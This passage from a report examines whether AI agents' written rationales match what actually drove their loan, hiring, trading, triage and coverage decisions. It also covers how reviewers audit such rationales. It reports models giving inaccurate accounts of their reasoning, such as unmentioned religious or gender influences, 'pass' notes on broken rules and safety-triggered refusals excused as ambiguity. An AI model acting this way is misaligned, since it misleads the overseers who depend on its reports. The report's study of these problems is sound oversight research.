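A supervisor could test the annuity note for the same problem. The agent wrote that $75,000 in savings should cover emergencies. An engineer could rerun the case with only $5,000 left after the new roof. If the agent recommends the exchange just as readily, the savings had little to do with its advice.

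*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared models' explanations with the measured influence of each input. Three small open-weight models estimated whether borrowers would repay, based on 21 facts from real LendingClub loan records. The researchers varied these facts to measure how much each one changed the estimates, and found that the models' explanations often didn't match the measurements. But in part of the test, they asked the models whether a feature such as income would help or hurt an application in general, without describing any borrower. A wrong answer there shows that a model describes its general behavior inaccurately, which is less serious than giving a false reason for refusing a particular loan.

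### Keeping the rules and writing about them

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' written awareness of rules separately from whether they followed them. Five models traded with simulated money in live stock and cryptocurrency markets for about 30 days from 13 April 2026, making decisions every four hours. In one version, they had to follow a hierarchy of rules. Hard limits came first, such as a ban on any single order worth more than 20% of the account. Agents could depart from client preferences, such as keeping 5–15% of the account in cash, for a good reason. Before each trade, the agent had to list every rule it had checked and state whether it had complied.

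A program checked the decisions against the rules. Another language model, which had access to the program's findings, then scored whether the agent's text identified the right rules and resolved conflicts between them in the right order. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Hard-rule pass rate | Hard and soft rules combined | Written awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.888 | 0.872 | 0.882 |
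| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.877 | 0.847 | 0.623 |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.834 | 0.751 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.682 | 0.634 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.511 |

Gemini came first on every measure and Qwen last, so keeping rules and writing about them well went together to some extent. The correlation between the last two columns is about 0.64, though five models are too few to establish much. But GPT-5.4 wrote about the rules slightly better than DeepSeek and broke the hard ones far more often, so a compliance officer who read only the written checks would have trusted the wrong agent. Comparing profits wouldn't have helped either, since both agents gained just over 5.7%.

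DeepSeek often followed the rules while writing little about them, and some of its explanations used wrong figures for its own holdings. GPT-5.4 and Qwen often broke the limit on how much of the account could be in one asset because they miscalculated. For example, if the limit is 30%, an agent with 25% of the account in one share would break it by ordering another 10%. If the agent compares only the new order with the limit, it will still write "pass". A supervisor could catch that mistake by checking the holdings in the log.

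The program could check these rules because most of them are numerical, but nobody has a program that determines whether an annuity is suitable. The written-awareness score also measures whether an agent understood the rules, not whether its stated view of the market was its real reason for trading. In other simulations, trading agents have given false reasons for their trades.

Tests of coverage decisions can also fail to show whether an agent's stated reason is the one it acted on. *CHI-Bench* (2026) includes prior authorization tasks in which the agent works for the insurer and must name the applicable policy section in its rationale. A rationale that omits the section fails, even if its clinical reasoning is sensible. This requirement makes a rationale easier to check, but an agent could decide for some other reason and then find the right section to cite.

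### Influences missing from loan and hiring explanations

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for influences that models do not mention when they assess job, loan and university applications. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's gender or how formally they write.
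2. It rewrites many applications in two versions that differ in one of these features.
3. The tested model decides both versions, and a statistical test checks whether its decisions favour one version.
4. If they do, and the model's reasoning cites the feature in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed, the researchers count it as an unmentioned influence.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

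A reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing the two files, because both explanations used the applicant's true figures and either would be plausible on its own. In the United States, lenders may not base credit decisions on religion.

Five of the seven models favoured women for loans without saying so, by 1.5–2.8 percentage points. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1–4.8 points, and two favoured formally written applications. Across the three tasks, every unmentioned gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. These effects are small, and about a third of them have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended feature, although the researchers discarded 42% of the suggested features to reduce this problem. When they gave a model hidden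 preferences, the method found 34 out of 40.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models. In loan cases, it wrote that they were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers count this as a mention, so they exclude the detail from their list of unmentioned influences. A compliance reviewer should be stricter, because a model can call a factor irrelevant and still be influenced by it.

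An older test may not describe a firm's current model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 models and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between generations. Removing names from résumés may not prevent bias. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found that models could infer ethnicity and gender from the languages and hobbies on anonymised résumés from Singapore. The models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

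An agent's archive of past cases can also influence its decisions. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a borderline refund request or insurance claim, and three similar past cases. When the researchers changed the recorded outcomes of the past cases from denial to approval, without changing the facts of any case, three recent models approved about 30–55 percentage points more of the new requests. The effect was only about 9 points when the past cases closely resembled a different request.

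In one test, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed a feature. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused all six times when the past cases were marked as denied, and approved all six times when they were marked as approved. One of those past customers had been banned for cheating, so the policy ruled out that customer's refund. DeepSeek's one-sentence reason cited similar past cases here, but Yao and colleagues did not score how often models disclosed the influence of past cases.

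The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers left out the recorded outcomes, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower after it saw past cases that deserved approval than after it saw ones that deserved denial, possibly because the new request looked weak by comparison. A firm that gives its agent earlier decisions as a guide therefore needs to log which ones the agent saw. Otherwise, one wrongly approved annuity exchange could lead to others, each with a plausible rationale.

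### Diagnosis and triage

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested language models' explanations of their answers to 30 questions from US medical licensing exams in *Walk the Talk?*. They removed one piece of information at a time, such as a symptom or a test result, and sampled 50 answers to each version. The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much each piece of information affected the answers and how often the explanations cited it as a reason. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With so few questions, the margins of error are too wide to rank the models. The models are also old by now.

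In one question, a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder collapsed at cheerleading practice and later refused fluids and food. Claude's choice of long-term treatment depended most on her mental state on arrival (alert and oriented), but Claude never mentioned this in its explanations. It almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which affected its choice much less.

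A patient's mental state is a legitimate factor in choosing between therapy and a psychiatric ward, so leaving it out of the stated reasons doesn't make the decision unsound. But a doctor who knew only those reasons would not realise that a mistake about the patient's alertness could change the recommendation.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts. They conclude that the answers did not depend on most of the cited reasons, and that the reasons were less faithful when the answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%).

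I doubt the figures show this. If a newborn has a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect that point to the same syndrome, deleting one finding leaves the others, and a good doctor would give the same diagnosis. Correct answers probably have more of this overlapping support. Wrong answers may also be less stable, so they would change more often whatever the researchers deleted. One of the models, OpenBioLLM, gave consistent answers in only 73% of identical reruns, so some of its changes after a deletion were probably due to chance.

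Measuring a model's confidence as well as its final answer can reveal effects that a count of changed answers would miss. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), researchers removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, from a case. Two models then favoured that diagnosis much less strongly, but only one changed its top diagnosis.

Triage, in which emergency staff decide who needs care first, resembles a judgment-based standard more than an exam question does. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) created 9,346 pairs of cases based on real hospital visits, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. The two patients in each pair differed only in gender and a first name chosen to match. Five models gave the two patients different urgency levels in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less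 urgent about twice as often as it did the man.

Random variation may explain some of these changes, but probably few of Gemini-3-Flash's. Its level changed in 11.7% of pairs, compared with 0.4% when the researchers reran identical cases. Removing the patient's name, age and gender cut the rate of changes to 0.5% and barely reduced the model's agreement with hospital staff. A brokerage could similarly remove the "preferred" mark from the list its agent sees, which would be more reliable than asking the agent whether the mark had mattered.

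Like Ross and Lo, Young and Matthews measured the influence but did not report whether the explanations mentioned it. Models may also use too little of the relevant information in triage. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models did no better with the full nurse-patient conversation than with the patient's opening complaint alone. A note could list everything the patient said later even if none of it had affected the urgency level assigned.

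Writing out reasons doesn't always improve decisions. In the triage study, when Young and Matthews asked the models to reason step by step, gender changed the decisions of four of the five models more often, and all five agreed less with hospital staff. Tan and colleagues likewise found that asking for explanations may amplify bias in hiring. Other results suggest that reasoning can reduce bias. Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring effects of 3–5 percentage points in models that reasoned first, while an earlier study of the same résumés found effects of 6–12 points and reported that reasoning reduced them. A firm would have to test whether written reasoning helps its own agent with the kind of decision it makes.

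### Deployed agents and disclosure decisions

Most of these experiments gave the model a short, tidy description and asked for a single decision. A working agent has to decide which documents to open and what to do when they conflict, and it may miss an important one. Zhao and colleagues came closest to these conditions because their agents gathered information for a month, but no client's money was at stake.

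Few studies have examined systems that firms or hospitals use, with their own product lists and protocols. In medicine, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) identifies faithfulness as the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. It describes a small study by Afolabi and colleagues in which only about 10% of the written reasoning steps individually affected the answer, but that study also used multiple-choice questions.

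Researchers have given even less attention to disclosure. They could test an agent's reasons for withholding a document by rerunning the case with the same chart and a different insurance claim. For the knee claim, this would show whether the agent left out the HIV test result because it was irrelevant or because it leaves out such results by default.

A different task used by Matton and colleagues suggests another test. They asked models which of two men, one rich and one poor, was incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, and their stated reason was that the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both models often picked one of the men, although the description was no clearer. The sensitive detail about wealth had apparently helped trigger the refusals, probably because of the models' safety training.

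An agent might withhold the psychiatrist's letter from the insurer reviewing the knee operation for a similar reason and write that the letter was irrelevant, even though it explains why the operation was delayed. A hospital could test that explanation by rerunning the case with a similar letter from a cardiologist who had delayed the operation over a heart problem. If the agent sends the cardiologist's letter, irrelevance was probably not why it withheld the psychiatrist's.

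## What reviewers can learn from reading a rationale

Rerunning a decision with one input changed takes an engineer and a working copy of the model. The principal who has seven business days to approve the annuity exchange will usually just read the note, and an SEC examiner may read the same note a year later. A clinician reviewing an AI's case for refusing a treatment is in a similar position. Some faults are visible in the text, but in several experiments, people and models accepted wrong answers more readily when a plausible explanation came with them.

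### What the text can reveal

A reviewer can notice omissions, contradictions and misapplied rules by reading the rationale alone. If the specimen note had no entry for lost benefits, the principal would know that one was missing because Rule 2330 requires it. The customer has $90,000 outside the annuity and needs $15,000 for a roof, so if the note listed $85,000 as remaining for emergencies, at least one of these figures would be wrong. The principal could also see that the agent had misapplied a rule if, for instance, it asked about exchanges in the past 12 months instead of the past 36.

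The principal usually needs a second document, such as the chat log, to catch a false statement about the case, like an invented request for a guaranteed income.

Reviewers can't detect an influence by reading a rationale that leaves it out. If the agent would have written exactly the same note with or without the "preferred" mark on the product list, even an expert can't learn anything about the mark from the note. To detect the mark's influence, someone has to rerun the decision or compare it with many others.

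### How reasons affect human reviewers

People often follow wrong advice from software even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

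Three experiments tested whether adding reasons to advice makes readers more or less likely to accept it when it is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults hard yes-or-no factual questions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The table gives the share of wrong advice that readers followed or, for the LSAT, failed to correct.

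| Experiment | Little or no explanation | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 25.0–30.6% | 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning; 63.3–80.0% with a ranked list of diagnoses |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 72.5% | 52.5% |

Explanations helped most on the LSAT, probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the passage. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, readers needed outside facts, but 189 of the 308 never opened any of the sources they were offered. Readers rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

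Some of the wrong explanations in that experiment contradicted themselves. In one, the answer to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was "yes", but the explanation listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for consistent wrong ones. The contradictions made readers less likely to agree, but readers still usually missed them or let them pass. A compliance department would do better to have software check the arithmetic in every note.

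Sources without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers to 68.2%, but adding an explanation raised it back to 76.9%. This suggests showing the principal the customer's profile and the two prospectuses before the agent's argument.

The radiologists' results are harder to interpret. Those who received step-by-step reasoning diagnosed 12.2 percentage points more cases correctly than those without AI, and 7.2 points more than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), which explains part of the gain.

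The ranked list is more worrying for documented rationales. It listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, much as the specimen note lists alternatives to the exchange. When its first choice was wrong, doctors still followed it most of the time. Each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and not always for the same patients, so the size of the difference between formats is uncertain. Still, a list of rejected alternatives may make a reader feel that somebody has already weighed them.

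References can have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answers with sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have rated them generously because they already found the AI's answer convincing. But the gap is large, and a reviewer could make a similar mistake with an annuity. The prospectus may confirm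 that the new contract guarantees $12,000 a year without showing that this customer needs the guarantee.

Training reviewers to be critical of AI may not be enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than colleagues who received sound advice, although consulting the model was voluntary. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

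A warning worked better when it included a cue about the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 physicians. Some saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the model's advice. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much the traffic-light signal contributed.

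There is less evidence about financial staff. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that professionals in interviews and workshops also often put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

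Reviewers can also be too sceptical. Gies Business (2026) describes experiments on auditors who discounted good AI-supported advice when it made them doubt their own AI skills. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) reports signs that auditors distrusted automated advice when its explanation was less specific. A vague note could therefore lead a principal to reject a good exchange, which would also leave the customer worse off.

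### Models as reviewers

A firm could have a second model read every note. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions about medical images, charts and photographs. Each model saw the image and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The researchers then added an explanation and changed nothing else.

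| Average across 14 models | Answer alone | With an ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The models accepted more answers, both right and wrong, and on average got no better at telling them apart. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a firm that tracked only accuracy could easily miss the change. Arguments written to be persuasive had about the same effect as plain explanations. Even on easy questions, which the models could answer correctly on their own 93% of the time, persuasive arguments cut the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

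The image is the source data in this experiment, as the prospectus and chat log would be for an annuity. When the researchers replaced it with a blank, models almost always became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the text still swayed most models even when they had the image.

Results varied greatly by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and slightly more with one. Models also rejected more wrong answers on average when told to judge conservatively or to answer the question themselves first, though the conservative instruction made one model slightly worse. A firm could go further by having the reviewing model assess the exchange before showing it the agent's note.

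Stronger models can sometimes use reasoning to find mistakes. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models check answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning trace that produced them. On one set of questions, a small model accepted about 50% of the wrong answers without the trace and about 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted about 29% without the trace and about 8% with it, but the share of right answers it rejected also rose, from 9% to about 44%. When a stronger model had written the traces, every reviewer accepted more wrong answers.

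Some older worries about model reviewers are out of date. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. For two models from 2024, swapping the order of the answers changed 21 and 37 more verdicts per 100 than chance would. For five models from 2026, the excess was at most 6. One of the older models favoured padded answers, while the new ones penalised padding.

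Style still affected the models' verdicts. Given two correct answers to a factual question, the five newer models picked the clearer one 94–98% of the time, but only 77–84% of the time after the researchers padded one of the answers or rewrote it in an emotional tone. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been right. But a reviewing model might mark down a sound note because it is long.

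The reviewing model's reasons for its verdict can be as incomplete as the agent's. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models favoured answers labelled as recent or as written by an expert, but rarely mentioned the labels when explaining their choices.

### How many records to read

Suppose 1% of a firm's notes are defective and a reviewer recognises every defective note. The chance that one randomly chosen note is clean is 0.99, so the chance that *n* of them are all clean is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, the reviewer needs this to be no more than 0.05:

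n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so 299 notes

If the reviewer recognises only 30% of defective notes, a random note reveals a defect with a probability of 0.003, not 0.01:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.997) ≈ 997.1, so 998 notes

Reading about 1,000 notes at 15 minutes each takes about 250 hours. But a reviewer who detects 30% of defective notes and finds none after reading only 299 can't conclude that fewer than 1% are defective, because a defect rate as high as about 3.3% would still be consistent with that result.

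The calculation assumes a random sample, so it doesn't apply if the reviewer picks the files that look risky. It also assumes that the defect leaves a trace in the text. If the detection rate is zero, as it is for an influence the agent never mentions, no sample is large enough. A firm can estimate the detection rate for other defects by slipping notes with known errors into the files under review.

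Software could read all the notes instead of a sample. The 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand comparisons, though a note with two prospectuses attached would cost more. Checking false alarms then becomes the main expense. Suppose a firm has 100,000 notes, 1% of them defective, and a model that matches the average performance in the study by Cai and colleagues. It would flag about 300 of the 1,000 defective notes and about 12,500 sound ones, so about one flag in 43 would be right. That study used hard questions about images, so a good model with a well-chosen checklist should do better. But even a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 990 mistaken flags among the 99,000 sound notes.

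### Comparing thousands of records

SEC examiners plan to use AI themselves, so they may soon read documents in bulk too. Older software works best on structured data such as trades. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* explains that language models can also search brokerage statements, internal records and emails for patterns.

The simplest check is to look for the same reason in many files. A search for repeated wording would have caught Australia's "cookie cutter" advice, but an agent can phrase one reason 300 ways. So a reviewer would first have a model reduce each note to a few fields, such as the recommendation, the main reason and the supporting facts. If the main reason in 300 notes is that the customer wanted a guaranteed income, the reviewer can compare those notes with the chat logs. If only 240 of the customers asked for one,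 the other 60 notes are false or at least unsupported, although each might have passed review on its own.

Comparing cases can also point to an influence that no note mentions. Suppose 400 customers all asked for a guaranteed income, and the product list marked the available new contract as "preferred" for half of them. Suppose also that the agent recommended an exchange to 160 of those 200 customers, but to only 90 of the other 200. The wish for a guaranteed income can't explain the difference, because everyone in both groups had it. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap is 35 percentage points, and chance would produce a gap of more than about ten points less than one time in twenty.

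The preferred contracts might simply be better, so the reviewer should next compare customers with similar finances whose new contracts had similar fees and guarantees. An examiner who sees several firms that use the same model could also check whether the agent favours different products at firms with different lists.

Searching for patterns also turns up false ones. A program that tests 200 unrelated patterns, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will flag about ten even if the agent has done nothing wrong. So a pattern is a reason to open the files and rerun some decisions before anyone accuses the firm of bias. Reviewers can also search only what the firm logged. If the firm overwrote its product list every month and kept no old copies, nobody could sort last year's customers by whether their contract had the mark.

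## Whether cheap machine-written rationales lose their value as evidence

A reviewer learns little from a convincing rationale if a model can write one as easily for an unsound decision as for a sound one. How much value rationales lose as evidence depends on how often bad decisions had convincing ones before models could write them, and on whether the reviewer can check anything besides the prose.

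### The likelihood ratio

A record is evidence that a decision was sound to the extent that it is likelier after a sound decision than after an unsound one. The likelihood ratio measures this:

Likelihood ratio = share of sound decisions with a convincing record ÷ share of unsound decisions with a convincing record

The reviewer multiplies the odds that the decision is sound by this ratio. At a ratio of 1, the odds stay the same and the record has no evidential value.

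Suppose 90% of decisions are sound, so the odds that a decision is sound are 9 to 1 before anyone reads its rationale. Suppose also that 95% of sound decisions and 30% of unsound ones get a convincing rationale. The ratio of those two rates is 3.17, so a convincing rationale raises the odds to 28.5 to 1, a probability of 96.6%. If a model then starts writing the rationales and the share of unsound decisions with a convincing one rises to 94%, the ratio falls to 1.01, and a convincing rationale raises the probability only from 90% to about 90.1%.

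That fall looks modest because most decisions were sound to begin with. The damage is clearer in the files a supervisor would choose to investigate. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions, 100 of them unsound.

| | 30% of unsound decisions get a convincing record | 94% do |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing records | 885, including 30 unsound decisions | 949, including 94 unsound decisions |
| Unconvincing records | 115, including 70 unsound decisions | 51, including 6 unsound decisions |

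Before the model wrote the rationales, a supervisor who investigated only the unconvincing files would have found 70 of the 100 unsound decisions. With the model writing them, the supervisor would find six this way. To find 70 by random selection, the supervisor would have to investigate about 700 decisions.

These percentages are invented, and the real ones will differ between firms. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, models judged answers about images. The measured ratio for a model's acceptance of an answer was 1.33 without an explanation and 1.24 with one.

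### Why the cost of writing matters

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an act that takes effort can reveal a hidden quality. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but a qualification can indicate it if able people need less effort to get one. Less able people could also get the qualification, but they wouldn't find it worth the effort.

The same reasoning applies to a broker's note. Suppose a convincing note for an annuity exchange saves the broker $200 worth of questions and delay. A broker who compared the contracts can write it in half an hour, at a cost of $50, while one who didn't has to invent a comparison that fits both prospectuses and the customer's file, which costs $300. Only the broker who compared them will write the note. If a model can draft either note for a dollar, both brokers will file one.

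Cheaper writing would do no harm if the careless broker's cost stayed above $200. The risk of discovery can also keep that cost high, since a broker who invents a customer's request may lose their career. As long as somebody checks, that risk doesn't fall when writing gets cheaper. An agent has no career to lose, so the penalty has to fall on the firm or on the person who signs.

### Application letters

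Freelance work provides some of the best evidence that a written signal can fail in this way. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Each applicant sent a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, for example whether the applicant seemed to understand the task. Click data showed how long many applicants had spent on their proposals.

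Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because applicants who tailored their proposals had put in more effort, and effort predicted whether they would complete the job.

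After language models came into wide use, employers were willing to pay much less extra for workers who tailored their proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, workers had put less effort into the more tailored ones.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation held the rest of the market fixed, but in the real market the number of applications per job also more than doubled, which could have changed how employers read them.

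Even before ChatGPT, the average applicant spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal, so a signal doesn't need to take much effort to be useful. But these employers had little other information, since ratings and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability. A principal reviewing an annuity exchange also has the customer's file and both prospectuses, and so loses less if the written rationale is uninformative.

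Other studies suggest that the damage depends on who gains from the tool and which parts of the text improve. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that access to the tool on Freelancer.com made letters more tailored and brought applicants more callbacks, and that weaker writers' letters improved most. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI also improved weaker applicants' letters most, but those applicants got no more interviews because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good human-written letters more.

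The economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can sometimes make differences in skill easier to see, according to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, empiricrafting's interview about his research. That could happen if skilled people benefit more from the tool than others do. The equivalent for an agent would be writing noticeably better notes when it had questioned the customer properly. A firm could test this by giving the agent incomplete files and checking whether reviewers found its notes less convincing.

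### AI scribes and medical bills

An AI scribe records a patient's visit and drafts the note, which the doctor reviews and signs. US insurers often pay more for a visit when the note supports a higher level of complexity, on a scale from 1 to 5. Notes that are fuller and easier to produce should therefore raise bills, and some evidence suggests they do.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe at one Californian health system with 867 who didn't. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (a standard measure of billed work) a week, which would be worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. They also had 0.80 more visits a week, which accounts for part of the increase. Insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims. We would expect this if the notes were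 accurate, but also if fuller notes made inflated claims convincing, and Holmgren and colleagues don't determine which explanation is right.

Estimates of the money involved vary widely. HIT Consultant reports $167.37 a month in extra visit revenue per clinician, while Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports $1,004 a month per provider at one health system.

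The extra billing may reflect real work. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, found that access to a scribe raised doctors' billed work by about 20% at a large academic health network. They attribute the rise in complex visits to care that doctors actually delivered. Their figures give this some support, because doctors had five or six more visits a month, about three of them at level 4 or 5. That share is roughly normal, judging by the six health systems in Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*.

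At those six systems, the share of new-patient visits at level 4 or 5 did rise, by about 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But Trilliant Health had no comparison group, the billing rules changed in 2021, and the period began well before most scribes arrived.

Some of the clearest evidence of diagnoses growing faster than treatment comes from insurers, who have an interest in finding it. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield plans. In hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with that diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3% in about three years, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%.

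Part of that increase may have corrected earlier omissions, since other hospitals recorded the diagnosis in about 8% of admissions throughout. Doctors can also treat milder anaemia without a transfusion. But at one hospital system where the diagnosis grew unusually fast, it rose from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions. An insurer's audit found that fewer than 20% of the cases there met clinical criteria, so the diagnosis on the bill had become weak evidence of the condition. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of admissions had anaemia that met the criteria. Wennberg and colleagues link the growth to AI only by its timing, so human coders may have produced much of it.

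A later Blue Cross Blue Shield study estimated that AI-assisted coding cost $942 million through 2025, as Emerson (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*. According to World Journal's *藍十字藍盾協會：醫院用AI處理病歷 請款增逾9億*, $653 million of this came from additional diagnoses without a change in treatment. The American Hospital Association replied that what matters is whether the patient's record supports the diagnosis, not whether hospitals report more diagnoses.

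That is the right test when the record contains independent evidence, such as a blood count, but it is much weaker if software both drafted the sentence in the chart and suggested the billing code.

Insurers have responded by giving the record less weight. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically paying many level 4 and 5 claims one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level, according to Dai, Kvedar and Polsky's *Policy brief* (2025). Advisory Board (2026) reports that many insurers do this to doctors whose billing is unusual, at an average cost of $50 a visit. The AHA objects in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that such programmes often cut payments without anyone reviewing the medical documentation, and it attributes the rise in complexity to older and sicker patients.

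If that complaint is accurate, a doctor who writes honest notes about unusually sick patients loses the same $50 as one who inflates claims. The most able freelancers in the simulation suffered in a similar way. Dai and colleagues add that insurers may lower their basic rates for everyone, so a doctor who never adopted a scribe could earn less than before.

In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports that companies that make billing tools blame the payment system rather than AI. Their argument has some merit, because a system that pays by the note encouraged longer notes before AI. Insurers can benefit too in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays a plan more when its members' records contain more diagnoses, which gives the plan less reason to challenge doubtful ones.

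### Appeals and denials

PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of hospital, insurance and technology leaders, describes software used on both sides when an insurer requires advance approval for a treatment. Some of it drafts hospitals' justifications and appeals, and some sorts requests for insurers. Several participants had seen "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiplied the messages about a single request, and one provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions".

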